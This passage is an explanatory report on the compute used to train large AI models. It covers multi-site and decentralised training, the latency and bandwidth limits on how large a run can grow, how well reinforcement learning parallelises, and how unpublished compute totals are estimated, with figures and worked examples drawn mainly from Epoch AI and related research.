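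Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, even a small difference in loss corresponds to a substantial difference in compute. Epoch AI estimates from these results that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the compute of a run with one copy to reach the same loss. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments by Charles and colleagues stop at eight copies, and it doesn't account for the penalty shrinking as models get larger.

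By the end of 2025, the largest models pretrained over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest models overall. One of them, INTELLECT-1, has 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens using DiLoCo. Its workers calculated for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for 7. A 72-billion-parameter model was still in training, using a variant of DiLoCo that also compresses the updates. Epoch AI found that the compute used by decentralised projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs overall. It considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible, but doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips this decade.

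### One model across several data centres

Large developers can lay their own fibre and keep synchronising at every step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), citing OpenAI and Google's Gemini team, lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. The developers have not published the distances. Google also split the training of Gemini 2.5 between several nearby data centre buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, and Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has said it wants to connect its AI data centres in different regions for large training runs. The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning to train across several sites.

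The main reason to spread training across sites is electricity. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, forecasts that single campuses will reach 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, while a network of sites across the United States could draw 2 to 45 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* also finds that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

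To test whether distance would slow training, Epoch AI worked through a 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. About 3.7 million GPUs would train for 100 days at 30% utilisation and use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The calculation goes as follows:

- The model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The square-root law of Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens.
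- The run then has 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each.
- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 km of fibre.
- With links of 6 petabits per second, an all-reduce takes about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5% of a step.

Even if no communication overlapped with calculation, the run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. DiLoCo would allow much slower links, but by Epoch AI's rule for extra copies, 23 sites would need about 1.8 times the compute. A company that can pay for the fibre is therefore better off synchronising at every step.

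The weakest assumption is the batch size, which is about 12 times the 94 million tokens that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. The law behind it comes from models with at most a few billion parameters. With batches of 94 million tokens, the run would have 21 million steps, and each could last only 0.4 seconds. A 220-millisecond all-reduce would then add more than half to the training time unless most of it overlapped with calculation. Failures could also be a problem, even at a single site. At Llama 3's rate per chip, a cluster of this size would have an interruption about every 50 seconds, so it would have to keep training while operators replaced faulty parts.

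Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, because one site is simpler to run and easier to adapt to new training methods. Several smaller sites can use spare capacity in different parts of the grid, and utilities find them less risky to supply than one large site. Epoch AI expects developers to split clusters above 10 gigawatts across several sites. It concludes that power limits at any one location are unlikely to slow the growth of training runs much, though developers still have to find the same total amount of power.

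## How large can a run become before more chips stop helping?

Training a very large model on a modest cluster would take years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished, so larger runs need more chips. Beyond some size, however, a bigger cluster no longer makes the run faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that size in 2024.

### Why a run has a deadline

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, looked for the run length that yields the most compute by a fixed date. An early start leaves more time, but a late start allows the developer to buy better chips. Suppose the compute that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run of t years then uses hardware that is worse by a factor of e^(−gt) than the hardware on sale when the run ends, so its total compute is proportional to

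t × e^(−gt)

If a run must end by a set date, its total compute is largest when it lasts 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate at which hardware improves. Hardware improved at a rate of 0.28 a year, which gives 3.6 years. Training methods also improve, and a run mostly keeps the method it started with, so the developer has to add that rate to g, which makes the best run shorter. Growing budgets are another reason to start later.

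| What improves while the developer waits | Combined rate per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, methods and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, methods and budget, with new chips added during the run | – | 10.2 months |

Although developers rarely have a fixed deadline, Sevilla and colleagues argue that the largest new model at any given time will come from the company whose run was closest to the best length. Companies that rent chips have even more reason to wait, because they can use a huge number of chips for a short time just before the deadline.

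Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster progress in methods (3-fold a year) and hardware (1.35-fold a year). The rates add up to ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, so the longest sensible run lasts 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and at that pace it will reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years. Further growth in training compute would then have to come from more or faster chips.

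Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this estimate because developers can add new chips during a run. But the 10.2-month case that Sevilla and colleagues added in 2026 shows that budgets still matter a little, because chips bought later would do more with a newer method. With Epoch AI's faster rates and the old rate of budget growth, the formula for that case gives about 6.6 months.

### Bandwidth and latency

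Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get within a three-month deadline before moving data became the main problem. The answer depends on whether bandwidth or latency limits the chips.

Bandwidth is the amount of data that a link or a memory chip can move per second. When it is scarce, chips wait for data and utilisation falls. But each new chip comes with its own links and memory, so the cluster still gets faster. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. If it falls as the cube root, a cluster with eight times as many chips runs at half the utilisation and does four times as much work.

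Latency is the minimum time a calculation or message takes, however little data it involves. If the operations that must run in order already fill a three-month training run, doubling the number of chips would only halve their utilisation.

In 2024 these delays were tiny compared with the time spent computing. A single matrix multiplication in the training of Falcon-180B, a large open model, took about a millisecond, while the minimum delay is a few microseconds. Latency can still be a problem in today's clusters when software sends many small messages. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about the Swiss model from the first section, describes how the fixed delays of many small gradient exchanges added up and slowed training even though the network had bandwidth to spare. The team merged the exchanges into fewer, larger ones.

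### The latency wall

To find the largest possible run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplified the model to a stack of layers, each with two matrix multiplications that must run one after the other. They also assumed 20 training tokens per parameter. The calculation goes as follows:

1. One multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds. About half of this is the shortest time they measured for a multiplication on an A100 chip, and the rest is for passing the result to other chips.
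2. With 100 layers, a training step has 200 multiplications in sequence on the way forward and 200 on the way back, so it takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds. The backward pass has another 200, but they can run alongside the others.
3. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion steps.
4. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it has 440 trillion parameters.
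5. Multiplying 6 × parameters × tokens gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

As a formula, this is

largest run = 120 × (deadline × batch size / (80 × layers × delay))²

The formula does not include the number of chips. The square arises because a larger model needs both more FLOP per token and more tokens.

A run of that size would use its chips very inefficiently. To keep a pipeline of 100 stages busy, the developer must feed in about 200 microbatches per step, and each stage does six multiplications for each microbatch. A step then takes at least 1,200 delays instead of 400. The achievable run size falls with the square of the step time, so tripling the step time cuts it by a factor of nine, and latency starts to reduce utilisation at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

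### The earlier fall in utilisation

Bandwidth becomes a problem much sooner. When a chip multiplies two square matrices, the arithmetic grows with the cube of their width but the data grows only with the square, so large multiplications keep the chip busy and small ones leave it idle while data moves. On an H100 using 8-bit numbers, the matrices must be about 900 wide for the arithmetic to take as long as moving the data to and from memory. Adding chips splits the same multiplication into smaller pieces, which makes idle time more likely.

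Links between servers are slower still. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a server with eight H100s can work at full speed only if it holds a block of parameters about 26,400 wide and processes about 590 tokens at a time. The number of pieces of this size in a training step determines how many servers it can keep busy. With 4 million tokens per step and a model with 100 layers, the largest efficient three-month run uses about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By their formulas, this run would train a model with 13 trillion parameters on roughly 2.5 million H100s.

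They checked this with a simulation that searches for the fastest way to split each run among chips. They set the limit at the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For ordinary dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the limit was 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the V100 chip of 2017, 3 × 10²⁸ on the A100 and 2 × 10²⁸ on the H100.

The H100 has a lower limit than the A100 because its connections are slow relative to its arithmetic. In the simple formula, the limit rises with the fourth power of network speed and the square of memory speed, and falls with the fourth power of arithmetic speed. From the A100 to the H100, arithmetic per server became 3.2 times faster, but the network became only 2 times faster and memory 2.2 times. These changes lower the limit by about a quarter.

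Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates are accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude. Some of their assumptions are also optimistic. For example, chips in the simulation never fail.

### How the limits depend on batch size

Both limits vary with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, so doubling the batch quadruples them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had to guess how fast the useful batch grows. They reasoned that the closer a model is to perfect, the more examples it takes to detect its remaining errors, and concluded that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of compute, a cautious assumption compared with other laws.

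| Law for batch growth | Growth of the batch for 100 times the compute | Compute at which utilisation falls |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption | 2.2× | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.0× | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 4.5× | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Small differences in growth have large effects because they compound. A larger batch makes a larger run possible, which can then use an even larger batch. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the DeepSeek law optimistic, partly because DeepSeek trained many of its models on more data than is compute-optimal.

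The middle row comes from Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, which summarised the paper in 2024 and reran its model with a law that Zhang and colleagues had published days earlier. Bergsma and colleagues have since measured nearly the same growth, so 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP now has better support than the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁸. The larger figure is still a long extrapolation, because the law implies a batch of about 340 million tokens at that scale, 3.6 times the largest that DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

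Recent training runs also suggest that the original assumption was too cautious. Under that assumption, a dense model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP has a batch of only 27 million tokens, while Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro used batches of 67 and 94 million tokens in much smaller runs. The comparison is loose because both are mixture-of-experts models, for which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow larger batches, and because both runs may have used batches large enough to waste data.

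### Depth, sparsity and faster networks

Developers could also build wider models with fewer layers. Halving the depth without changing the number of parameters would quadruple both limits. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew as the 0.27 power of the number of parameters, which nearly cancels the cautious growth in batch size. If depth instead stayed at 100 layers while batches grew at the cautious rate, the latency wall would move to about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, according to the formula. But Hoffmann and colleagues didn't test whether their choice of depth was best, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much worse a shallower model would be.

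Training on more data per parameter lowers the latency wall. With 200 tokens per parameter, about as many as for the Swiss model, and the same batch size and depth, the wall would be ten times lower, at about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, because the same compute would be spread over more steps. The extra data would also raise the critical batch size, which would offset part of the reduction.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to assess. Each expert receives only some of the tokens, so its multiplications are smaller. If a model has E experts and sends each token to one of them, the limits are E times lower at the same batch size. A batch √E times larger would cancel this reduction. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that mixture-of-experts models can use batches of that size, but had no direct evidence for it. Under this assumption, the H100 limit for these models is 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly higher than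 for dense models.

The simulation also tested better hardware. NVLink is the fast connection that links the eight chips inside an H100 server.

| Hardware | Compute at which utilisation falls, dense models |
|---|---|
| H100 cluster | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays ten times shorter | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP |

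Either improvement alone gains a factor of 5 to 20, but together they gain a factor of more than 2,000. Reducing latency will probably be the harder of the two. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

### The forecast in late 2026

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach the utilisation limit in about three years, around late 2027. The figures Epoch AI published with the forecast imply a later date. Epoch AI put the largest known run in 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so reaching the limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP required a 400-fold increase. If training compute grows by a factor of 4 to 5 each year, that takes about four years.

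On the same trend, the largest run in late 2026 would use about 10²⁷ FLOP. The known runs are somewhat smaller. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a fortieth of the utilisation limit.

Some undisclosed runs may be larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP for its Mythos model. In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, relayed Anthropic's statement that most Claude models released that year used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will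 use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even that would be less than a tenth of the limit, so no run has yet tested the forecast.

Runs have probably stayed below 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for reasons other than data movement. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, notes that each GPT model used to be about 100 times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern, but OpenAI made it smaller after the very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many users.

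The hardware for a run at the limit may exist soon. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. At that rate, by about spring 2028, one site could complete a 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run in three months.

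By then the limit will probably be higher. The H100 servers in the model have fast links between only eight chips. According to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Google's Ironwood chips come in groups of 256 to 9,216 that share a fast network. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had already considered a similar arrangement for the H100, with NVLink between servers as well as within them. In that case, bandwidth is no longer the main constraint, and utilisation stays high until latency reduces it in runs of about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. How much newer systems raise the limit depends on their network speed relative to their arithmetic speed, since faster arithmetic alone lowers it.

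*Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still uses the original figures of 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, without adjusting them for newer chips or batch-size laws. Epoch AI's 2024 recalculation with the law of Zhang and colleagues remains more useful, though it too assumes H100s.

### Power, chips and data

In "Can AI scaling continue through 2030?", Epoch AI compared latency with three other limits on how large a training run developers could carry out by 2030.

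| Limit | What Epoch AI expects by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across the United States | 2 to 45 gigawatts for one developer | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
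| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by 2030, with power the first constraint and chips the second. Latency matters only for runs at least 15 times larger.

Epoch AI's latency range includes Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but partly because differences in their assumptions cancel out. Epoch AI assumed longer delays, since a message between many servers passes through several levels of the network. In its example of a cluster with 300 million H100s, each layer adds 400 microseconds to a step, compared with 36 in the simpler calculation. It also assumed many more layers, but it allowed nine months of training instead of three and batches of 60 million tokens instead of 4 million. The example comes to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

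The comparison lists latency as a main limit but not the earlier fall in utilisation. If that fall began at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, Epoch AI's run for 2030 would use ten times that much compute, which would still be possible but expensive. If batch size and depth grow equally, the number of chips that a model can keep busy grows only as the square root of its training compute. With the expected decline in utilisation, ten times the compute would then take about 15 to 18 times as many chips. If batch size instead grew as Zhang and colleagues measured, utilisation would not fall until 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and power and chips would run short first.

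Money may also run short before latency matters. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it. By that estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030. For a while, a company could still enlarge its biggest runs faster than its total stock grows by giving them a larger share of its chips.

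## Does reinforcement learning parallelise as well as pretraining?

Reinforcement learning parallelises less well than pretraining. The limits in the previous section are for pretraining, which uses existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its own training data, one token at a time. Developers can generate thousands of attempts at once, so this stage can also fill a very large cluster, but extra chips do very little to shorten the time each attempt takes.

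### How the loop works

Reinforcement learning repeats five steps:

1. The developer gives the model a batch of tasks, or prompts, such as mathematics problems.
2. The model makes several complete attempts at each task, called rollouts.
3. A program or another model scores every rollout.
4. The optimiser changes the parameters to make good rollouts more likely and bad ones less likely.
5. The updated model starts on the next batch.

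GRPO, a common method, compares each rollout's score with the average for the same prompt. If two of eight rollouts are correct and score 1, and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct rollouts get a value of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before any rescaling. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict the score and compares each rollout's score with that prediction.

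To generate one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and it can then use them for many rollouts at once. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for a model with 110 billion parameters, going from 1 rollout to 32 makes each token take 2.3 times as long, so total output per second rises almost 14-fold. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate at which an H100 generated tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model rose almost in proportion to the number of rollouts, up to about 128. Below that number, spreading the same rollouts over more chips lowers each chip's output and hardly shortens the wait.

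Rollouts also differ greatly in length. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a length of 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer for hard problems. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong et al., 2025) reports that in some tasks the longest 1% of rollouts are at least ten times as long as the median. Chips that finish early then sit idle until the few longest rollouts are done, and generation can take up to 83% of the running time.

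This sets a minimum time for the whole run. If each of 1,000 updates has to wait for a one-hour rollout, the run takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days, however many chips it uses. With ten-hour rollouts, the run takes almost 14 months. A pretraining step in the 1,000-chip example from the first section took 4.2 seconds. Developers can lower the minimum by making fewer, larger updates, or by not waiting for every rollout to finish.

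### When larger batches save time

Li and colleagues, a team at Tencent, studied larger batches on a fixed set of chips. They started from a simple relation:

time to target = rollouts needed / rollouts processed per hour

A larger batch saves time only if it raises throughput by a larger factor than it raises the number of rollouts needed. For example, if training with a larger batch takes 60% more rollouts, throughput has to rise by more than 60%.

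The team used GRPO to train a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 4,853 mathematics problems. Each update used 64 to 4,096 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, and the learning rate grew with the square root of the batch size. The table shows what each run needed to score about 77% on competition problems.

| Prompts per update | Updates | Rollouts | Hours | Throughput (128 prompts = 1) |
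|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 | 1.25 |
| 512 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 | 1.36 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 | 1.41 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,610 | 14.7 | 1.30 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,610 | 14.0 | 1.36 |
| 256, learning rate unchanged | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 | 1.17 |

The model needed the same number of rollouts at batch sizes from 128 to 1,024 prompts, so a batch eight times larger needed an eighth of the updates. Higher throughput cut the training time by 29%. At 2,048 prompts, past the critical batch size, the model needed 60% more rollouts, and training took longer than with 128. Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without adjusting the learning rate increased the rollouts needed by 67% and the training time by 42%.

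These figures are coarse because the team tested the model only at intervals. The run with 2,048 prompts had already reached 79.6% when the team counted its rollouts, so the real penalty may be smaller than 60%. The run with the unchanged learning rate needed somewhere between 50% and 67% more rollouts.

The time savings come mainly from generation. In a second workload, which used PPO on one of Tencent's own models, quadrupling the batch raised generation time from 39 seconds to only 68, so generation ran 2.29 times faster per sample. In the GRPO runs, quadrupling the batch made generation only 1.36 times faster. A whole run gains less than generation does, because update time grows in proportion to the batch.

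With more chips, the largest batches might still be worth using. The run with 4,096 prompts needed 6 updates, compared with 15 for 1,024 prompts. With enough chips, each update would take only as long as its slowest rollout. If that rollout took an hour, the larger batch would finish in about 6 hours instead of 15. But these were short runs on a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they can't show how large a batch would be useful over thousands of updates.

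### Training on slightly outdated rollouts

In synchronous training, the next batch can't start until the slowest rollout has finished and the model has been updated. In asynchronous training, some chips keep generating rollouts while others update the model, so the rollouts come from parameters that are a few updates old. Li and colleagues used asynchronous training in their runs.

Outdated rollouts are less useful because they show how an earlier version of the model behaved. To correct for this, developers weight the rollouts, or individual tokens in them, by how likely the current model is to produce them compared with the old one. Piché and colleagues capped the weights at 5, because a few large weights would make the gradient noisy. They measured the remaining value of the data with the effective sample size:

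effective share = (sum of weights)² / (number of samples × sum of squared weights)

Four samples with equal weights have a share of 1. With weights of 5, 1, 1 and 1, the share is 64/112, or 0.57, so the four samples are worth about as much as 2.3 fresh ones.

Their system, PipelineRL, reduces the delay by loading new parameters in the middle of a rollout. The generating chips pause briefly, then continue the half-written text with the updated model. On 128 H100s, PipelineRL trained a 7-billion-parameter model to the same reward about twice as fast as the fastest stable conventional setup, which made 32 updates from each set of rollouts. Conventional training diverged with 64 updates per set. The twofold gain is partly an estimate because the team extrapolated the conventional system's speed from tests on fewer chips.

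PipelineRL can't use unlimited chips either. Doubling the number of chips doubles the throughput, but it also makes the earliest tokens in a rollout twice as outdated, and at some point the model learns less from each rollout.

Laminar, a system by Sheng and colleagues, lets each group of generating chips fetch the newest parameters whenever it finishes its rollouts. No group waits for another, and each rollout comes from a single version of the model. Laminar also moves unfinished long rollouts onto a few chips so the others can start new ones, which made generation 26% faster in one test. On mathematics tasks, its training throughput averaged 2.56 times that of verl, a synchronous system, and reached about 5.5 times.

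Even so, adding chips brought lower returns than in pretraining. With a fixed batch, Laminar achieved 53.7% of the ideal speed-up on mathematics between its smallest and largest clusters, while the best rival achieved 33.6%. The Swiss team from the first section achieved 80% in pretraining with 128 times as many chips, also with a fixed batch. The comparison is rough because the models and clusters differ.

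Higher throughput also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Laminar reached a given reward 1.77 times as fast as the next-best system, the synchronous verl, with a 7-billion-parameter model, and 1.59 times as fast with a 32-billion-parameter model. The other asynchronous systems processed more tokens per second than verl but didn't learn faster, because their rollouts came from outdated or mixed versions of the model.

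Other developers report better results for their own asynchronous systems. *DORA* (2026) reports a speed-up of up to 2.12 times over synchronous training with no loss in learning, and describes a production run on thousands of chips for a model with about 500 billion parameters. *Relax* (2026) cites a speed-up of up to 2.77 times for AReaL, one of the systems that did worse than verl in the tests by Sheng and colleagues. Each team chose its own tasks and baselines, so these figures can't rank the systems.

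Discarding the most outdated rollouts is a simple way to limit the damage, but *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that this may remove the harder problems, because their rollouts take longest to generate. *DORA* also describes the longest rollouts as often the most valuable. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) instead proposes a weighting rule that limits the bias from old data. The rule gave the best results of the methods tested in a simulation where longer answers were more outdated.

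Limiting how outdated rollouts can be also sets a new minimum training time. If a rollout can be at most eight updates old, the model can be updated only about eight times during the rollout. With one-hour tasks, 1,000 updates then take at least 125 hours, or about 5 days instead of 42. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that a limit of eight worked best in their setup. They used PipelineRL's method, which lowers this minimum because the later tokens in a rollout come from newer parameters.

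### Predictable gains and ceilings

Khatri and colleagues also asked whether developers can predict the gains from more reinforcement learning, as scaling laws do for pretraining. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and fitted the share of unseen problems it solved as

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C₀/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C₀ is the compute that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, three times C₀ gives 90% of the possible gain. Tripling the compute again gives 99%.

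They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and extended it to 100,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely. A separate run on a larger mixture-of-experts model was also predictable, and the larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Different training recipes had different ceilings. For example, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference for the same model, so its effect depends on the rest of the recipe. PipelineRL's method reached about the same ceiling as a more common asynchronous method, but with less compute.

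Two of the changes that raised the ceiling also slowed learning at first, but they affect parallelism in opposite ways. Larger batches can be split across more chips, while raising the limit on rollout length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens makes rollouts take longer.

The ceilings apply to one model and one set of problems. A score can't exceed 100%, so a curve that levels off doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general is running out of gains. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is more pessimistic. It estimates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data are thin and that training has probably become more efficient since those models were trained. It adds that reinforcement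 learning can teach a model tasks it could not do before with any amount of thinking time.

### A growing share of compute

Reinforcement learning used to take a small share of training compute. For R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicted that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the compute of the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then slow to that of training compute overall, about fourfold a year.

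Developers had good reason to expand reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan uses these versions as an example of how much reinforcement learning can add.

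The best available figure for the current share is an outside estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that between early 2024 and late 2026, reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5% to 55% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. These shares cover all the companies' computing, so they don't show how any one model's training compute is divided. Lambert notes that training after pretraining also needs compute for models that grade rollouts and for monitoring. OpenAI put monitoring at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

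### Why longer tasks are harder to speed up

As models improve, developers train them on longer tasks. Lambert shows data from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts from one day of a production run. The last column of the table shows how long 1,000 updates would take if each waited for a rollout of median length.

| Task | Median time | Median turns | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 2 minutes | 1 | 1.4 days |
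| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 | 5 days |
| Using tools | 12 minutes | 13 | 8 days |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 | 24 days |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 | 35 days |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 | 40 days |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 | 65 days |

Waiting for the slowest rollout would take longer still, while asynchronous training would take less time. In tasks with many turns, the model also has to wait for other programs, such as software tests, and faster AI chips don't shorten those waits. Piché and colleagues expect that with enough chips, learning speed will depend on how fast a single rollout can run and how quickly its environment responds.

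Long rollouts also provide little feedback for the compute they use. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that a task near the limit of a model's ability can take more than a million tokens. If the only feedback is success or failure, the model gets at most one bit of information from all those tokens. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently. Epoch AI's cost estimates assume 5–20% utilisation for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pretraining.

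Some tasks are hard to run in parallel. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all practise on the same online shop without being blocked. Developers can build copies of websites and office programs for training, but this takes a lot of human work.

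## How fast is training compute growing, and what drives the growth?

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, an online summary from November 2026. Most of the numbers behind this trend are estimates, because companies rarely publish the parameter counts, token counts or chip hours needed for an exact calculation.

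### Estimating an unpublished total

Sometimes a company gives only the chip time. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days on V100 chips. Epoch AI assumed that the model used 16-bit numbers, which sets the peak speed at 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and guessed a utilisation of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Counting operations avoids having to guess utilisation. In the larger Transformer of 2017, the forward pass takes 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token and the backward pass takes twice as much. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues published a figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than three times as high, which they got by multiplying chip time by an assumed speed. The two figures would agree if the chips had run at 30% of that speed.

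For some models, the only evidence of training compute is the cost. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimates that training used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even an exact cost would leave a wide range. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that a chip-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00 and that pretraining uses 15–35% of peak speed. Together, these ranges allow almost a fivefold difference in FLOP for the same money.

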